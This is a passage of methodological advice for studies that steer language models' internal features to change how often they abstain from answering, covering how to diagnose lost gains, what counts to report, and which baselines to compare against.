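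Retuning one choice at a time helps identify why a gain disappears on a new model or prompt set. If changing the steering coefficient restores the gain, the old coefficient was the problem. If only new features restore it, the original features probably do not cover that kind of question. If nothing restores it, the model may have no usable signal at the chosen layer and token positions.

A steering study should report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions before and after steering, separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. It should also count how many answers became abstentions and how many abstentions became answers, because these changes can cancel out in the net figure. It should give the steering strength as a multiple of the residual stream's norm at the steered tokens, alongside the feature's natural range. For a gated method, it should state how often and how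 strongly the gate acted on each prompt set. People should check a sample of steered and unsteered replies from every model, so that differences in wording are not counted as differences in abstention.

Researchers should put a tuned prompt, a dense direction and random directions through the same procedure, including the test with frozen settings. A method that needs new settings for each question set could still suit a developer with one narrow application, but its scores should be labeled as tuned performance rather than transfer.
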